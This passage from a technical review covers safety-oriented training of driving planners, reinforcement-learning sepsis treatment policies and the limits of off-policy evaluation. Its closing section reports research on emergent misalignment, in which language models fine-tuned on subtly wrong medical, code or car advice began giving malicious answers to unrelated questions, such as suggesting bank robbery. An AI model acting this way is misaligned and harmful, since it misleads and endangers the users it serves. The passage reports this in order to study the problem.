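| Full SafeAlign-VLA | 98.6 | 98.1 | 81.7 | 89.1 |

The version with the best overall score was not the safest. Adding the pairs to supervised training gave the best results on collisions and time to collision but reduced progress somewhat. The second stage recovered that progress but made the planner slightly less safe. A developer who cared mainly about collisions would choose the version in the second row.

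Tian and colleagues also tested the planner on DeepAccident, a set of crash scenarios simulated in CARLA. It collided in 3.36% of cases, about a third fewer than the 5.13% for the best alternative. The alternatives were general vision-language models. The comparison did not include the same planner trained without the risky paths as negatives, so it cannot show how much of the improvement came from them.

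SafeAlign-VLA's NAVSIM result was good but not the best at the time. DriveDPO had already scored 90.0, using laser scans as well as cameras. Two months before SafeAlign-VLA, *Unleashing VLA Potentials in Autonomous Driving via Explicit Learning from Failures* (2026) reported 91.0. Its planner also receives feedback on failed attempts, and training keeps a corrected path only if it scores higher than every path the planner found without help.

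### Near-expert failures in NegWAM

The newest of these methods, NegWAM, uses negative examples that are even closer to good driving. *Reinforcing End-to-End Autonomous Driving Safety via Negative-Aware Planning* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) starts with a planner that predicts future camera images together with its own path. Sampling from this planner could not supply failures, because eight paths for the same scene differed by only two centimetres on average. NegWAM instead searches for failures in a fixed collection of about 16,000 paths.

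For each training scene, the search keeps paths whose average distance from the human driver's is between 0.3 and 1.0 metres and whose safety score is zero. That score is NAVSIM's extended version, EPDMS, which multiplies in four tests:

$$\text{EPDMS} = NC \times DAC \times DDC \times TLC \times (\text{weighted average of the other measures})$$

$DDC$ measures whether the car drives in the correct direction, and $TLC$ measures whether it obeys traffic lights. The average covers time to collision, progress, lane keeping and comfort. Almost 86% of the training samples had at least one failing path within a metre of the human's path, typically 0.8 metres away.

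Training then adds a loss that pushes the planner's path away from each of these failures:

$$\max(0,\; 0.9\,a - d)$$

Here $a$ is the distance from the failing path to the human's, and $d$ is the distance from the failing path to the planner's. Suppose $a$ is 0.8 metres and the planner's path lies directly between the other two.

| Planner's distance from the human path | Distance from the failing path | Loss |
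|---|---|---|
| 0 m | 0.8 m | 0 |
| 0.08 m | 0.72 m | 0 |
| 0.3 m | 0.5 m | 0.22 |
| 0.8 m | 0 m | 0.72 |

At the human path, $d = a$, so the loss is zero and does not conflict with imitation there. It is also zero for any path within a tenth of $a$ of the human's, which is 3 to 10 centimetres for the distances in use. In the earlier theory of repulsion, the push could grow without limit, a problem this loss avoids by becoming zero.

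A second loss trains the planner's network to rank the human path above the failures for a given scene, which helps it learn which actions to reject in which situations. Zhang and colleagues remove the ranking component after training, so it adds no computation during driving but also cannot block a bad path.

NegWAM, which builds on the planner DriveWAM, was tested on NAVSIM's ordinary test scenes and on a harder set. BeyondDrive, an earlier method for learning from near-expert failures, was rebuilt on the same planner.

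| Measure | DriveWAM | BeyondDrive | NegWAM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard scenes, EPDMS | 37.7 | 38.8 | 40.4 |
| Ordinary scenes, EPDMS | 92.2 | 92.9 | 93.3 |
| Ordinary scenes, stays on drivable area | 96.7 | 97.7 | 98.4 |
| Ordinary scenes, no at-fault collision | 98.4 | 98.2 | 98.1 |

NegWAM had the best overall scores but slightly more collisions than the planner it started from. The pattern was the same in the hard scenes, where it was much better at staying on the drivable area but had marginally worse collision results. A likely reason is that a path within a metre of a careful driver's often crosses a kerb but seldom hits a moving car, and the search treats every score of zero alike, whatever failure caused it. If so, most of the failures would teach the planner about road edges.

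On the hard scenes, extra training without any negatives raised the score from 37.7 to 38.2. Adding only the loss that pushes the planner away from failures gave 39.1, adding only the ranking loss gave 38.8, and adding both gave 40.4. The negatives therefore account for about 2.2 of the 2.7 points gained. These scores may be slightly too high, because the benchmark has no separate validation set and the effects of different settings were reported on the same hard scenes. Other settings scored between 39.0 and 39.8, which is still above BeyondDrive.

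Some planners without this training score close to NegWAM or far above it. SpanVLA scored 40.1 on the hard scenes. PDM-Closed, which follows hand-written rules and receives the true positions of other road users, scored 56.6. DriveFuture, a learned planner, scored 34.6 alone and 55.5 when a separate component rated candidate paths before the car chose one. By this measure, checking paths before choosing one may therefore help much more than teaching a planner which paths to avoid.

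Results were less encouraging on another benchmark, HUGSIM, in which the planner's actions determine what happens next. NegWAM was not trained for this benchmark. Its overall score rose from 27.2 to 30.6, but the gain came entirely from easy scenarios, where its score rose from 64.0 to 81.7. Its score fell from 16.1 to 14.2 in hard scenarios and from 12.6 to 10.8 in extreme ones. Zhang and colleagues also show a scene in which NegWAM drove into a stopped vehicle while the original planner slowed down behind it. They state that their evidence provides "no formal safety guarantee".

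### What the scores leave open

In most of these experiments, the program that selected the negative examples also scored the trained planner. DriveDPO learns to avoid paths with low NAVSIM scores, SafeAlign-VLA uses the score to choose its safer paths and reward the planner, and NegWAM collects paths that score zero. A higher score therefore shows that the planner has learned the program's definition of safe driving. If that definition is wrong or incomplete, the planner will learn the error and the test will not detect it.

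Shang and colleagues acknowledge that the NAVSIM score cannot capture every risk. Short following distance is probably one example. Time to collision ignores the possibility of sudden braking, so constructed negatives would include tailgating at a steady speed only in scenes where the car in front happened to brake.

The evaluation of NAVSIM's hard scenes also waives a penalty when the human driver committed the same violation. This is sensible if the driver crossed a line to pass a broken-down van or if the map was wrong. But it also excuses a planner for copying a real offence, which is the behaviour that negative training is supposed to remove.

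Replayed traffic can make a maneuver look more dangerous or less dangerous than it would be on the road. If the planner merges into a gap that the recorded driver left alone, the car behind still moves as it did in the recording. A real driver might have slowed down, so the program may reject a workable merge as a crash. A real driver might also have braked hard and been hit from behind by a third car, which the replay would not show. NAVSIM's hard scenes include a second stage in which other traffic reacts, but NegWAM collected its failures in replayed traffic.

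Scores that combine safety and progress can also improve while violations become more common. TakeAD's planner tended to stay stopped, so Liu and colleagues added a rule that made it creep forward after 2.5 seconds if no vehicle was in front. The driving score rose from 56.3 to 61.8 because the car finished more routes, but the score for avoiding violations fell from 0.77 to 0.67. The rule was risky because the planner could detect traffic lights but not whether they were red.

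Even a perfect result on a good test leaves a surprising amount of risk. Suppose a planner makes $n$ lane changes without a violation. If its true violation rate is $p$, the chance of such a clean record is $(1-p)^n$. Any rate for which this chance is at least 5% is compatible with the result at 95% confidence, so the highest compatible rate is

$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

| Lane changes without a violation | Highest compatible rate |
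|---|---|
| 300 | 1 in 100 |
| 3,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| 3,000,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 |

A system with zero violations in 3,000 lane changes could still have a violation rate as high as 1 in 1,000. At that rate, the 513 million lane changes by Tesla's system would include about 513,000 violations. A single violation in the 3,000 would raise the upper limit to about 1 in 630.

NAVSIM's 12,000 test scenes add up to only about 13 hours of driving. A planner that got through all of them without a collision could still crash as often as once in 4,000 scenes, or about every four and a half hours, in similar conditions. None of the planners tested here came close to avoiding every collision.

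The calculation also assumes that the lane changes are independent and resemble those the car will face in use. A thousand passes through the same junction provide much less evidence than one pass through each of a thousand junctions, and a test that includes little dense traffic is weak evidence of how well the car merges in it. Developers need to repeat the test after retraining, because a new version can fail where the old one was safe, as NegWAM did behind the stopped vehicle.

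## Finding and avoiding harmful treatments in hospital data

Developers of driving planners can create examples of failures missing from their logs, but researchers studying treatment policies have to look for harmful treatments in records of what doctors did. Much of this research concerns sepsis because doctors treating it in intensive care face the same two choices repeatedly.

### Sepsis as a series of decisions

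Sepsis can lower a patient's blood pressure until the organs receive too little blood. Doctors can raise the pressure with intravenous fluids, which increase blood volume, or with vasopressors. *Artificial intelligence in health care* describes the traditional approach, in which doctors aim for a mean arterial pressure above 65 mmHg, give fluids until they stop helping, and then start a vasopressor if the patient is still in shock.

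Excess fluid can collect in the tissues and damage organs, and sudden changes in a vasopressor dose can make blood pressure swing dangerously. The best balance between the two treatments is uncertain. According to *Arise fluids* (2026), treatment guidelines make no specific recommendation about when to start vasopressors, and practice varies. This makes the records useful, because similar patients received different treatment.

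The doctor decides on both treatments again every few hours, but survival, the most important outcome, is known only at the end. A patient who dies may have received 17 good decisions and one bad one, and the outcome alone is not enough to identify the bad one.

### The AI Clinician

The best-known system of this kind is the AI Clinician, which Komorowski, Celi and colleagues (2018) presented in *The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*. They developed it on 17,083 admissions from MIMIC-III, a predecessor of the Boston database described earlier, and tested it on 79,073 admissions to 128 other American intensive-care units.

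The researchers took up to 72 hours of each stay and divided them into four-hour steps, so a full record contains 18 decisions. A clustering algorithm used 48 recorded variables to sort patients' conditions into 750 groups, which served as the states. Each action combined one of five fluid levels with one of five vasopressor levels, giving 25 possible actions. The only reward came at the end of the record and was +100 if the patient survived or −100 if the patient died.

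The researchers then counted how often each action took patients from one state to another. These counts gave the transition probabilities $P(s' \mid s,a)$, from which an algorithm calculated the value of every action:

$$Q(s,a) = \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\left[R(s') + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a')\right]$$

With $\gamma = 0.99$, a death late in the stay counts nearly as much as an early one. In each state, the reinforcement learning policy recommends the action with the highest value, which can differ from what doctors usually did. Komorowski and colleagues excluded transitions that occurred fewer than five times in the training data, to keep the policy from recommending treatments that doctors almost never gave.

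The resulting policy recommended less fluid and more vasopressor than doctors gave. Doctors in the test hospitals gave vasopressors 17% of the time, and the policy would have given them 30% of the time. Its estimated value was 84.5, against 56.9 for the doctors. Mortality was lowest among patients whose doses were close to the policy's recommendations.

No patient had received treatment from the AI Clinician, so both findings depend on how well old records can score a new policy.

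### Scoring a policy that nobody followed

Off-policy evaluation estimates how a new policy would do from records of someone else's decisions. A common method, importance sampling, weights each patient by how much more likely the new policy was than the doctors to choose the treatments in that patient's record. For a stay of $T$ steps, the weight of patient $i$ is

$$w_i = \prod_{t=1}^{T} \frac{\pi_{\text{new}}(a_t \mid s_t)}{\pi_{\text{doctors}}(a_t \mid s_t)}$$

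The weighted version of the method then averages the patients' discounted rewards $R_i$:

$$\hat V = \frac{\sum_i w_i R_i}{\sum_i w_i}$$

If the new policy always picks a single treatment, a patient's weight falls to zero if the doctor chooses differently even once. Suppose doctors choose the recommended treatment 60% of the time at each of 18 independent steps. The share of records that match throughout is $0.6^{18} \approx 0.0001$, so only about eight of the 79,073 test admissions would have nonzero weight.

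| Agreement at each step | Records that match for 4 steps | For 9 steps | For 18 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 13% | 1.0% | 0.01% |
| 80% | 41% | 13% | 1.8% |
| 90% | 66% | 39% | 15% |

Short stays are far more likely to match a policy at every step, so they dominate the estimate. Real decisions are also not independent. A stable patient who needs no drugs can match a cautious policy throughout. Such patients increase the number of matches but make the matched group less like the patients for whom the advice matters.

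Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues (2018), in *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings*, measured the problem on a similar sepsis policy. Of 3,855 test patients, an average of only 25 had a weight above zero. These patients' stays averaged 3.7 steps, compared with 13 for all patients. Even a policy that always chose the doctors' most common treatment matched only 167 patients.

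The AI Clinician's developers softened their policy for the evaluation, giving its recommended action a probability of 99% and spreading the remaining 1% over the other 24 actions. This keeps every patient's weight above zero. But if a doctor was equally likely to give the recommended treatment or a particular alternative, choosing the alternative just once makes the patient's weight about 2,400 times smaller. A few patients whose treatment closely matched the policy can therefore determine the result.

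The published scores suggest that this happened. A patient who survives after 18 steps contributes $100 \times 0.99^{17} = 84.3$ to the estimate, almost exactly the policy's median score of 84.5. For a stay of 14 steps, which is about average, a score of 84.5 corresponds to a death rate of about 2%, compared with 16.4% among patients in the test hospitals.

It is hard to believe that adjusting fluids and vasopressors would prevent almost nine in ten of those deaths. *The PRECISIO Pipeline* (2026) notes that randomised trials have found no difference in outcomes between generous and restrictive use of fluids. A policy tailored to each patient could do better than either strategy, but the score more likely arose because most of the weight fell on patients who happened to survive.

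### When treating nobody scores well

In *Does the "Artificial Intelligence Clinician" learn optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, Jeter, Josef and colleagues (2019) pointed out another warning sign in the AI Clinician's results: a policy of never giving either treatment usually scored higher than the doctors.

The developers answered in *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* (Komorowski, Celi and colleagues, 2019). They explained that when the method scores this policy, it effectively discards everyone who received a drug, which leaves the healthiest patients. They added that the AI Clinician has no such bias towards inaction, because it recommends vasopressors more often than doctors give them.

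Their explanation is correct, and Gottesman and colleagues had found the same effect, but it does not make the comparison valid. The method scored the doctors on all their patients and the no-drug policy on patients who needed no drugs. It also scored the AI Clinician mainly on patients whose treatment matched its advice, so the higher score may reflect who those patients were. *Unifying Cardiovascular Modelling with Deep Reinforcement Learning for Uncertainty Aware Control* (2021) omits statistical off-policy evaluation partly for this reason. Under such evaluation, a policy that withheld treatment from every critical patient could score well because doctors so rarely withhold it.

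The finding that patients did best when their doses matched the recommendations is no more reliable. Gottesman and colleagues plotted mortality against the gap between actual and recommended doses for three policies: one learned from data, one that chose at random, and one that never treated anyone. All three curves were U-shaped, with the lowest mortality near a gap of zero. The three curves for vasopressors were indistinguishable. Sicker patients receive larger doses and die more often, so a policy that mostly recommends small doses will appear to match the doses that survivors received. Three of the AI Clinician's five authors had co-written this warning months before their own paper used the same kind of plot.

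One possible remedy is to ask experts how patients would have done under treatments they did not receive. *Counterfactual-Augmented Importance Sampling for Semi-Offline Policy Evaluation* (2023) tests this idea in a sepsis simulator. With ideal answers, the estimates ranked policies almost perfectly, with a correlation of 0.995. Real experts would have to guess, and they often disagree about difficult sepsis cases.

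### Untreated low blood pressure and other objections

Jeter and colleagues also tried to recreate the AI Clinician. They used 5,366 patients who had received both fluids and vasopressors, and shortened the time steps to one hour. For one patient, the recreated policy recommended no treatment for much of a 15-hour period in which blood pressure was below the 65 mmHg target.

The developers objected that this was a different model trained on different patients, and that one selected case proves little. They also noted that the patient's own doctors had tolerated a pressure of about 50 for more than ten hours, so the case was probably unusual. This is a fair answer to the single example, but Gottesman and colleagues had also found that their learned policy often recommended minimal treatment for the sickest patients. Nearly all of these patients had received aggressive treatment and many had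 died, so the algorithm preferred options that doctors had rarely or never tried.

Excluding rare actions should reduce this problem, and the developers offered evidence that it had. In 513 of the 750 states, doctors had chosen the recommended action more than 5% of the time. In the other 237, they had chosen it at most 5% of the time. Those recommendations may be good treatments that doctors neglect, or they may only look good because the few patients who received them were lucky.

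The recommended treatment also depends too heavily on how patients are grouped into states. Gottesman and colleagues sorted the same patients into 100 groups several times, changing only the random starting point of the clustering. The policies learned from the new groupings agreed with the original policy on just 26% of treatment choices. The AI Clinician's developers built 500 models and kept the one with the best lower confidence bound, a procedure that can favour models that scored well by chance. Testing the chosen model on other hospitals was therefore a valuable check, although they used the same scoring method there.

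Jeter and colleagues also disputed the reward. They wanted the system to earn credit for restoring blood pressure, since it could not otherwise learn what vasopressors are for. The developers replied that improving short-term measurements can worsen survival, as trials had shown. More recent work on sedation supports the developers. In *On Safer Reinforcement Learning for Sedation and Analgesia in Intensive Care*, Romero-Hernández and Camara (2026) trained one policy to reduce pain and another to reduce both pain and deaths. Patients whose doctors agreed more with the pain-only policy were slightly more likely to die (a correlation of 0.119), while agreement with the joint policy correlated with lower mortality (−0.316). Differences in how ill the patients were could affect these correlations too, but the results are a good reason not to train on comfort or blood pressure alone.

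The developers conceded that four-hour steps were coarse. A vasopressor acts almost at once, so a patient can collapse, receive the drug and recover within one step. Research on this problem continues in *Exploring Time-Step Size in Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Treatment* (2025) and *The impact of temporal resampling on the safety of clinical reinforcement learning* (2026), which is a simulated trial.

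### Looking for dead ends

Fatemi, Killian and colleagues argued in *Medical Dead-ends and Learning to Identify High-risk States and Treatments* (2021) that hospital records are rarely good enough to identify the best treatment, but may be good enough to identify some treatments to avoid. They looked for dead ends, states from which a patient will die whatever treatment follows.

The method uses two value functions. The first, $Q_D$, comes from a problem in which the only reward is −1 when the patient dies, so $-Q_D(s,a)$ is the risk of death after treatment $a$ in state $s$ if all later treatments are the best possible. The second, $Q_R$, comes from a problem in which the only reward is +1 for recovery, so it gives the best achievable chance of recovery after $a$. Neither problem discounts later rewards.

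If every stay ends in death or recovery, the exact values satisfy $Q_R = 1 + Q_D$, so the second function adds no information. In practice, two neural networks estimate the functions separately, and the method flags a treatment as dangerous only when both estimates indicate that it is.

The cap on dangerous treatments follows from the definition of $Q_D$:

$$Q_D(s,a) = \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\left[r(s') + \max_{a'} Q_D(s',a')\right]$$

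There are four kinds of next state. Immediate death contributes −1 through the reward $r$. A dead end contributes −1 through the second term, because even the best later treatment ends in death. Recovery contributes 0. Any other state contributes minus the risk that remains under the best later care. Let $F_D$ be the probability of immediate death, $P_D$ the probability of entering a dead end, and $M_D$ the total remaining risk from the other states. Then

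$$-Q_D(s,a) = P_D + F_D + M_D \;\ge\; P_D + F_D$$

Fatemi and colleagues want a policy to avoid a treatment at least as strongly as the treatment leads to death or a dead end. If $P_D + F_D$ is at least $\lambda$, the policy should choose the treatment with probability at most $1-\lambda$. They achieve this with the rule

$$\pi(a \mid s) \le 1 + Q_D(s,a)$$

The proof is that if $P_D + F_D \ge \lambda$, then $-Q_D \ge \lambda$, so $1 + Q_D \le 1 - \lambda$, and a policy that satisfies the rule is also at most $1-\lambda$.

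Here is an invented treatment with a total risk of 80%.

| What follows the treatment | Probability | Risk of death with the best later care | Contribution to total risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate death | 10% | 100% | 10% |
| A dead end | 60% | 100% | 60% |
| A serious but treatable state | 20% | 50% | 10% |
| Recovery | 10% | 0% | 0% |

Here $Q_D = -0.8$, so the policy may choose the treatment at most 20% of the time.

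The cap limits this treatment but still permits it. A policy at the cap would give it to 20 of every 100 patients in the same state, and at least 16 of those 20 would die. Even one such death is too many if a harmless alternative exists.

For the sickest patients, the cap has the opposite problem. Suppose a doctor has three options, with risks of 80%, 90% and 95%. The rule caps their probabilities at 20%, 10% and 5%, which add up to only 35%, but the probabilities must add up to 100%. No policy can obey the rule here, because the rule compares each treatment with certain survival instead of with the alternatives. Comparing the options would be more useful to the doctor, since the first is 10 points less risky than the second.

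### What the dead-end study found

Fatemi and colleagues used records of 19,611 sepsis patients from MIMIC-III, of whom 1,881 died. They kept the four-hour steps and the 25 actions but replaced the 750 fixed groups with a neural network that summarised each patient's history. They held back 2,942 patients for testing, including 282 who died.

A state was given a red flag when the median estimated risk across the 25 treatments was at least 25% and the median chance of recovery was at most 75%. These thresholds worked best on the data, but they are far from the theory, in which a dead end has a risk of 100%. The researchers warn that a red flag does not mean the patient is certain to die.

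The method flagged non-survivors more often as death approached. Up to 48 hours before death, it identified 2.7% of non-survivors as already on a path to unavoidable death, with a false-positive rate of 0.2%. At 24 hours, it flagged more than 12% of the treatments given to non-survivors, with 0.6% false positives. Among non-survivors, 32.6% stayed red-flagged for more than eight hours, compared with 0.5% of survivors.

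The false-positive rates are low, but far more patients survived than died. If the 48-hour rates applied to the whole test set, the method would correctly flag about eight patients who died and wrongly flag about five who survived. A doctor who stopped treatment because of a flag could therefore kill patients who would have recovered.

To study the timing, the researchers aligned the records of 151 patients by each patient's first flag, red or yellow (a looser warning). The estimated values began to fall sharply four to eight hours before that flag, when doctors were also giving much more fluid and vasopressor. By the method's estimates, at least a fifth of the available treatments were safer than the ones the patients received.

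Fatemi and colleagues suggest that the choice of treatment may have helped push some patients into dead ends. The same pattern would appear if doctors had noticed patients deteriorating and responded with more treatment. Survivors and non-survivors had similar severity scores before this point, which the researchers take as evidence that the two groups started out similar, but similar scores cannot rule out unrecorded differences.

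Some dead ends may also result from decisions to stop treatment. The study counted the last entry in a non-survivor's record as death, even where staff had disconnected life support or the patient had asked to stop treatment. A system trained on these records could learn that a condition is hopeless because doctors used to stop treating it. Komorowski and colleagues tried to remove such patients from their data by excluding people who died soon after their vasopressors were stopped.

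### Planning for the worst outcomes

An average can hide a small chance of disaster, especially when the data are thin. Killian, Parbhoo and Ghassemi (2023), in *Risk Sensitive Dead-end Identification in Safety-Critical Offline Reinforcement Learning*, therefore estimated a whole distribution of outcomes for each treatment. Their method, DistDeD, replaces the average with the conditional value at risk (CVaR), the mean of the worst share $\alpha$ of outcomes. The cap becomes

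$$\pi(a \mid s) \le 1 + \text{CVaR}_{\alpha}(Z_D(s,a))$$

where $Z_D$ is the distribution whose mean is $Q_D$. Because the mean of the worst outcomes cannot exceed the mean of all of them, the new cap is never looser than the old one.

It can be far tighter. If the network learned the distribution exactly, every outcome would be either −1 for death or 0 for survival. With $\alpha = 0.1$, a 5% risk of death means that half of the worst tenth of outcomes are deaths.

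| Risk of death | Original cap | Cap with $\alpha = 0.1$ |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 98% | 80% |
| 5% | 95% | 50% |
| 10% | 90% | 0% |
| 80% | 20% | 0% |

An exact version would therefore forbid every treatment with a risk of 10% or more, which could leave many sepsis patients with no permitted treatment. Trained networks give smoother estimates, and hospitals could choose a larger $\alpha$. Killian and colleagues present the method mainly as an early-warning system for patients' conditions, which is a better use for it.

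DistDeD was tested on 6,188 patients from MIMIC-IV, 836 of whom died, using one-hour time steps. It warned about 10 hours earlier on average than the original method. This alone is weak evidence of improvement, because any method can warn earlier if it is made more sensitive, and DistDeD also flagged survivors earlier.

A better measure is the area under the curve (AUC), which compares how many non-survivors and survivors a method flags at every threshold. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect.

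| Method | AUC |
|---|---|
| Original dead-end method | 0.663 |
| With a penalty on overoptimistic values | 0.769 |
| With distributions of outcomes | 0.774 |
| DistDeD, with both | 0.791 |

Either change alone produced most of the improvement. The penalty lowers the estimated values of treatments that the data do not support, a standard precaution in offline learning that the original method lacked. With the penalty in place, considering the worst outcomes added only 0.022. Killian and colleagues make no causal claims about individual treatments and say the method needs more validation before hospitals use it.

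### Limits inferred from doctors' doses

Inverse constrained learning can look for unsafe treatments by inferring which doses doctors avoid, without waiting for deaths. Fang, Liu and Gong (2024) applied it to sepsis in *Offline Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Safe-Critical Decision Making in Healthcare*. They began with the faults of an existing sepsis policy, trained with an algorithm called DDPG. It recommended vasopressor doses above 0.75 micrograms per kilogram per minute in 7.4% of cases, compared with 2.3% for doctors, and changed the dose by more than 0.75 between steps 21% of the time, compared with 2.5% for doctors.

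Such methods normally need a simulator, but Fang and colleagues instead trained a model to imitate both the doctors' decisions and the patients' responses. They set unrealistically good target outcomes for this model, which pushed it towards generating records of extreme treatment. A second network then learned to assign high penalties to the invented records and low penalties to the real ones. Because the second network considers a patient's history, it can in principle penalize a sudden jump to a high dose differently from a gradual increase.

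A policy trained with these costs never recommended a dose above 0.75 or a change that large. But its highest dose was 0.11, near the bottom of the typical range of 0.1 to 0.2 that Fang and colleagues give. They criticise a hand-written cost because the policy trained with it avoided high doses by never giving the drug. A policy that stops at 0.11 could also badly undertreat a patient in severe shock.

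The evidence that the policy would save lives has the weaknesses described above. One test took equal numbers of survivors and non-survivors and measured the share of survivors among the half whose doses were closest to the policy's. For vasopressors, that share was 65.2%, compared with 62.5% for the same policy without the inferred costs. But survivors tend to receive smaller doses, so a low-dose policy should do well on this test whether or not it is good.

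Two off-policy evaluation methods disagreed about the policy. Weighted importance sampling ranked it first of ten, and doubly robust estimation ranked it last. Doubly robust estimation also put a policy of giving every patient the maximum dose in second place, so its rankings cannot establish that a treatment policy is safe.

The inferred cost also rose with patients' mortality, which Fang and colleagues take as a sign that it measures the quality of doctors' decisions. But it rose with organ failure and blood lactate too, so it may simply measure how ill the patients were.

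### Tests at the bedside

Some recent studies address narrower questions. OVISS, a reinforcement-learning study, examined when to add vasopressin as a second vasopressor for patients already receiving norepinephrine. Fewer choices at each step should make it easier to find patients whose care matched the model's policy. The Bottom Line's *OVISS* reports that the study drew on 14,453 patients from four American datasets and trained the model on 3,608 of them. Patients whose care matched the model's advice had lower hospital mortality, according to Lesnick, but this was a retrospective association, so differences in illness severity could still explain it.

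Other researchers are trying to make policies easier to check. *Formally Verifying and Explaining Sepsis Treatment Policies with COOL-MC* (2026) applies formal verification, which can prove that a policy meets a stated requirement. The proof applies to a mathematical model of patients, so its value depends on how accurate that model is. *Evaluable Language-Model Treatment Policies for Sepsis Resuscitation via Offline Value-Guided Selection* (2026) extends the field to language models and also relies heavily on offline scoring.

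The AI Clinician has come closer to real use than most of these systems. In the first stage of testing, it ran in "shadow mode" on data from two British hospital groups, with its advice hidden from the doctors on duty. MedPath's *Passive Evaluation in Operational Environment of the AI Clinician Decision Support System* describes the aim as comparing the system's recommendations with actual decisions. Off-duty intensive-care doctors also reviewed its advice. Shadow mode can expose recommendations that doctors consider dangerous without putting any patient at risk, but it cannot show whether following the advice would help patients.

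According to Veeva's *AI Clinician XP2*, the system was to run in real time at the bedside in the second stage, in four intensive-care units, three in one hospital group and one in another. This stage was designed to test whether doctors found the tool acceptable and whether it worked technically, in preparation for later trials, and not to measure survival.

A survival trial would have to be much larger. It would need about 5,100 patients in each group to have the usual 80% chance of detecting a fall in mortality from 16.4% to 14.4%. That would be feasible, since sepsis affects about 250,000 people a year in Britain. A recent review, *Hyper-inflammation and immunosuppression*, still calls for prospective evaluation before hospitals adopt such policies.

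### Ruling out treatments or recommending them

Fatemi and colleagues make a good case for using records to rule out treatments instead of recommending them. A system that recommends the best of 25 treatments has to estimate the effects of all of them well, including those doctors rarely gave. It can advise against a treatment with enough evidence about that treatment alone. A mistake in ruling out a treatment may also do less harm. If a system wrongly excludes one of several adequate treatments, the doctor can use another, whereas a wrong recommendation directs the doctor to a bad one.

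This argument fails when the excluded treatment is the only one that could save the patient. Suppose a rescue drug lowers the risk of death from 95% to 80% for patients whose desperate condition the record does not capture. Other patients look the same in the data but are much less ill. They do not receive the drug, and 15% of them die. A dead-end network would estimate a risk of 80% with the drug and about 15% without it. The resulting caps are 20% for giving the drug and 85% for withholding it, so the system would steer doctors away from the drug for the patients who need it.

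This is confounding by severity again. Ruling out treatments does not protect against it and may make it worse, because the treatments that precede the most deaths are often those that doctors reserve for the sickest patients. More records from the same hospitals would not help, since doctors there would still choose the drug for reasons that are not in the data.

The risk is smaller for some exclusions than for others. Pharmacology supports a warning against a sudden tenfold dose increase, and a doctor can usually reach the same dose more gradually. A warning against high-dose vasopressors in severe shock has little support beyond the deaths of people who received them, and the alternative may be to let the patient's blood pressure collapse. Hospitals should allow a system to block a treatment only when there is evidence from outside the records that it does harm and when a reasonable alternative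 exists.

Warnings about a patient's condition are better supported than warnings about treatments. The claim that patients like this one often die under current care is a prediction that researchers can test on patients held out from training, as Killian and colleagues did. But researchers cannot determine from held-out records whether a particular drug is causing those deaths. On the present evidence, dead-end analysis is more useful for alerting doctors to patients in danger than for advising them which treatments to avoid.

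## Incorrect medical advice in the training of language models

The sepsis policies chose among 25 combinations of doses, but a language model, the kind of system behind chatbots, can recommend any treatment that can be put into words. Many doctors already ask language models for advice, and *First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025) reports that 66% of American physicians use them. These models also learn largely by imitation, so wrong medical advice in their training text can teach them to give wrong advice. In some experiments, it also made them give harmful answers on subjects unrelated to medicine.

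### Written answers as demonstrations

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. In pretraining, the first and longest stage, it learns to predict the next token in a huge collection of text. Developers then fine-tune it on a smaller set of questions and answers. In the fine-tuning that Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, describe, only the answers count towards the loss. For a question $x$ and an answer $y$ of $T$ tokens, the loss is

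$$L(\theta) = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1})$$

Training a language model to predict the next token of medical answers is behavioural cloning. The situation is the question and the answer so far, and the action is the next token. A wrong treatment plan in the training text is therefore an undesirable demonstration, like an unsafe lane change in a driving log.

Most of a wrong medical answer may be correct. A single wrong word can make "Take two tablets every four hours" a dangerous overdose, but the training loss gives that word the same weight as the others. Labelling the whole answer as bad also marks its correct parts as bad, just as labelling a whole drive as unsafe does with its safe parts.

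### Bad advice that spreads to other subjects

Language models fine-tuned on one narrow kind of bad behaviour can start to behave badly in other ways too, which researchers call emergent misalignment. Betley and colleagues discovered it in 2025, when a model fine-tuned to write insecure code began giving malicious answers to unrelated questions.

Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI tested whether training a model on bad advice makes it misaligned in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025). They had GPT-4o write 6,000 questions in each of eight fields, including health, law and car maintenance. For each question, it also wrote a correct answer, an obviously wrong one and a subtly wrong one. The researchers fine-tuned a separate copy of GPT-4o on each set of answers and tested the copies on 44 prompts. They counted an answer as misaligned if it showed an intent to harm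 or control people, or promoted illegal or unethical acts.

Training on every set of wrong advice caused broad misalignment, while training on the correct sets did not. When asked for quick ways to make money, a copy of the model trained on wrong advice about cars suggested robbing a bank. Subtly wrong advice caused slightly more misalignment than obviously wrong advice. This is a problem for anyone checking medical text, because subtle errors are also harder to spot.

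Ten of the 44 prompts were about health, so the health-trained copy's score partly reflects what it learned directly. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) avoided this by using only prompts outside the training subject. A model trained on bad medical advice still gave misaligned answers 26.8% of the time, compared with 34.5% for one trained on risky financial advice.

That study followed a line of work begun by Turner and colleagues in *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* (2025). They released sets of bad medical, financial and sports advice, and found that the effect does not require a large model or extensive retraining. According to Wang and colleagues, models with as few as 14 billion parameters could give misaligned answers 40% of the time while remaining coherent 99% of the time. In *Correct, Don't Delete*, Epifano (2026) trained a model of that size on the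 medical set and measured misaligned answers 28.5% of the time, even though half of the training data was harmless chat.

Domingues and colleagues tested eight models and found almost no misalignment in copies trained on good answers to the same questions, which means that fine-tuning alone does not explain these rates. They also found that models with similar overall rates could misbehave in very different ways, such as giving dangerous instructions or deceiving the user, so a single percentage is a poor measure of the danger to patients.

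### How much wrong advice it takes

Wang and colleagues varied the share of wrong answers while keeping the total at 6,000. Misalignment appeared when 25% of the health answers were subtly wrong, but only when 75% of the code was insecure. The researchers warn that 25% is not a lower bound. Measurements inside the model had already changed at 5%, when its answers still looked normal.

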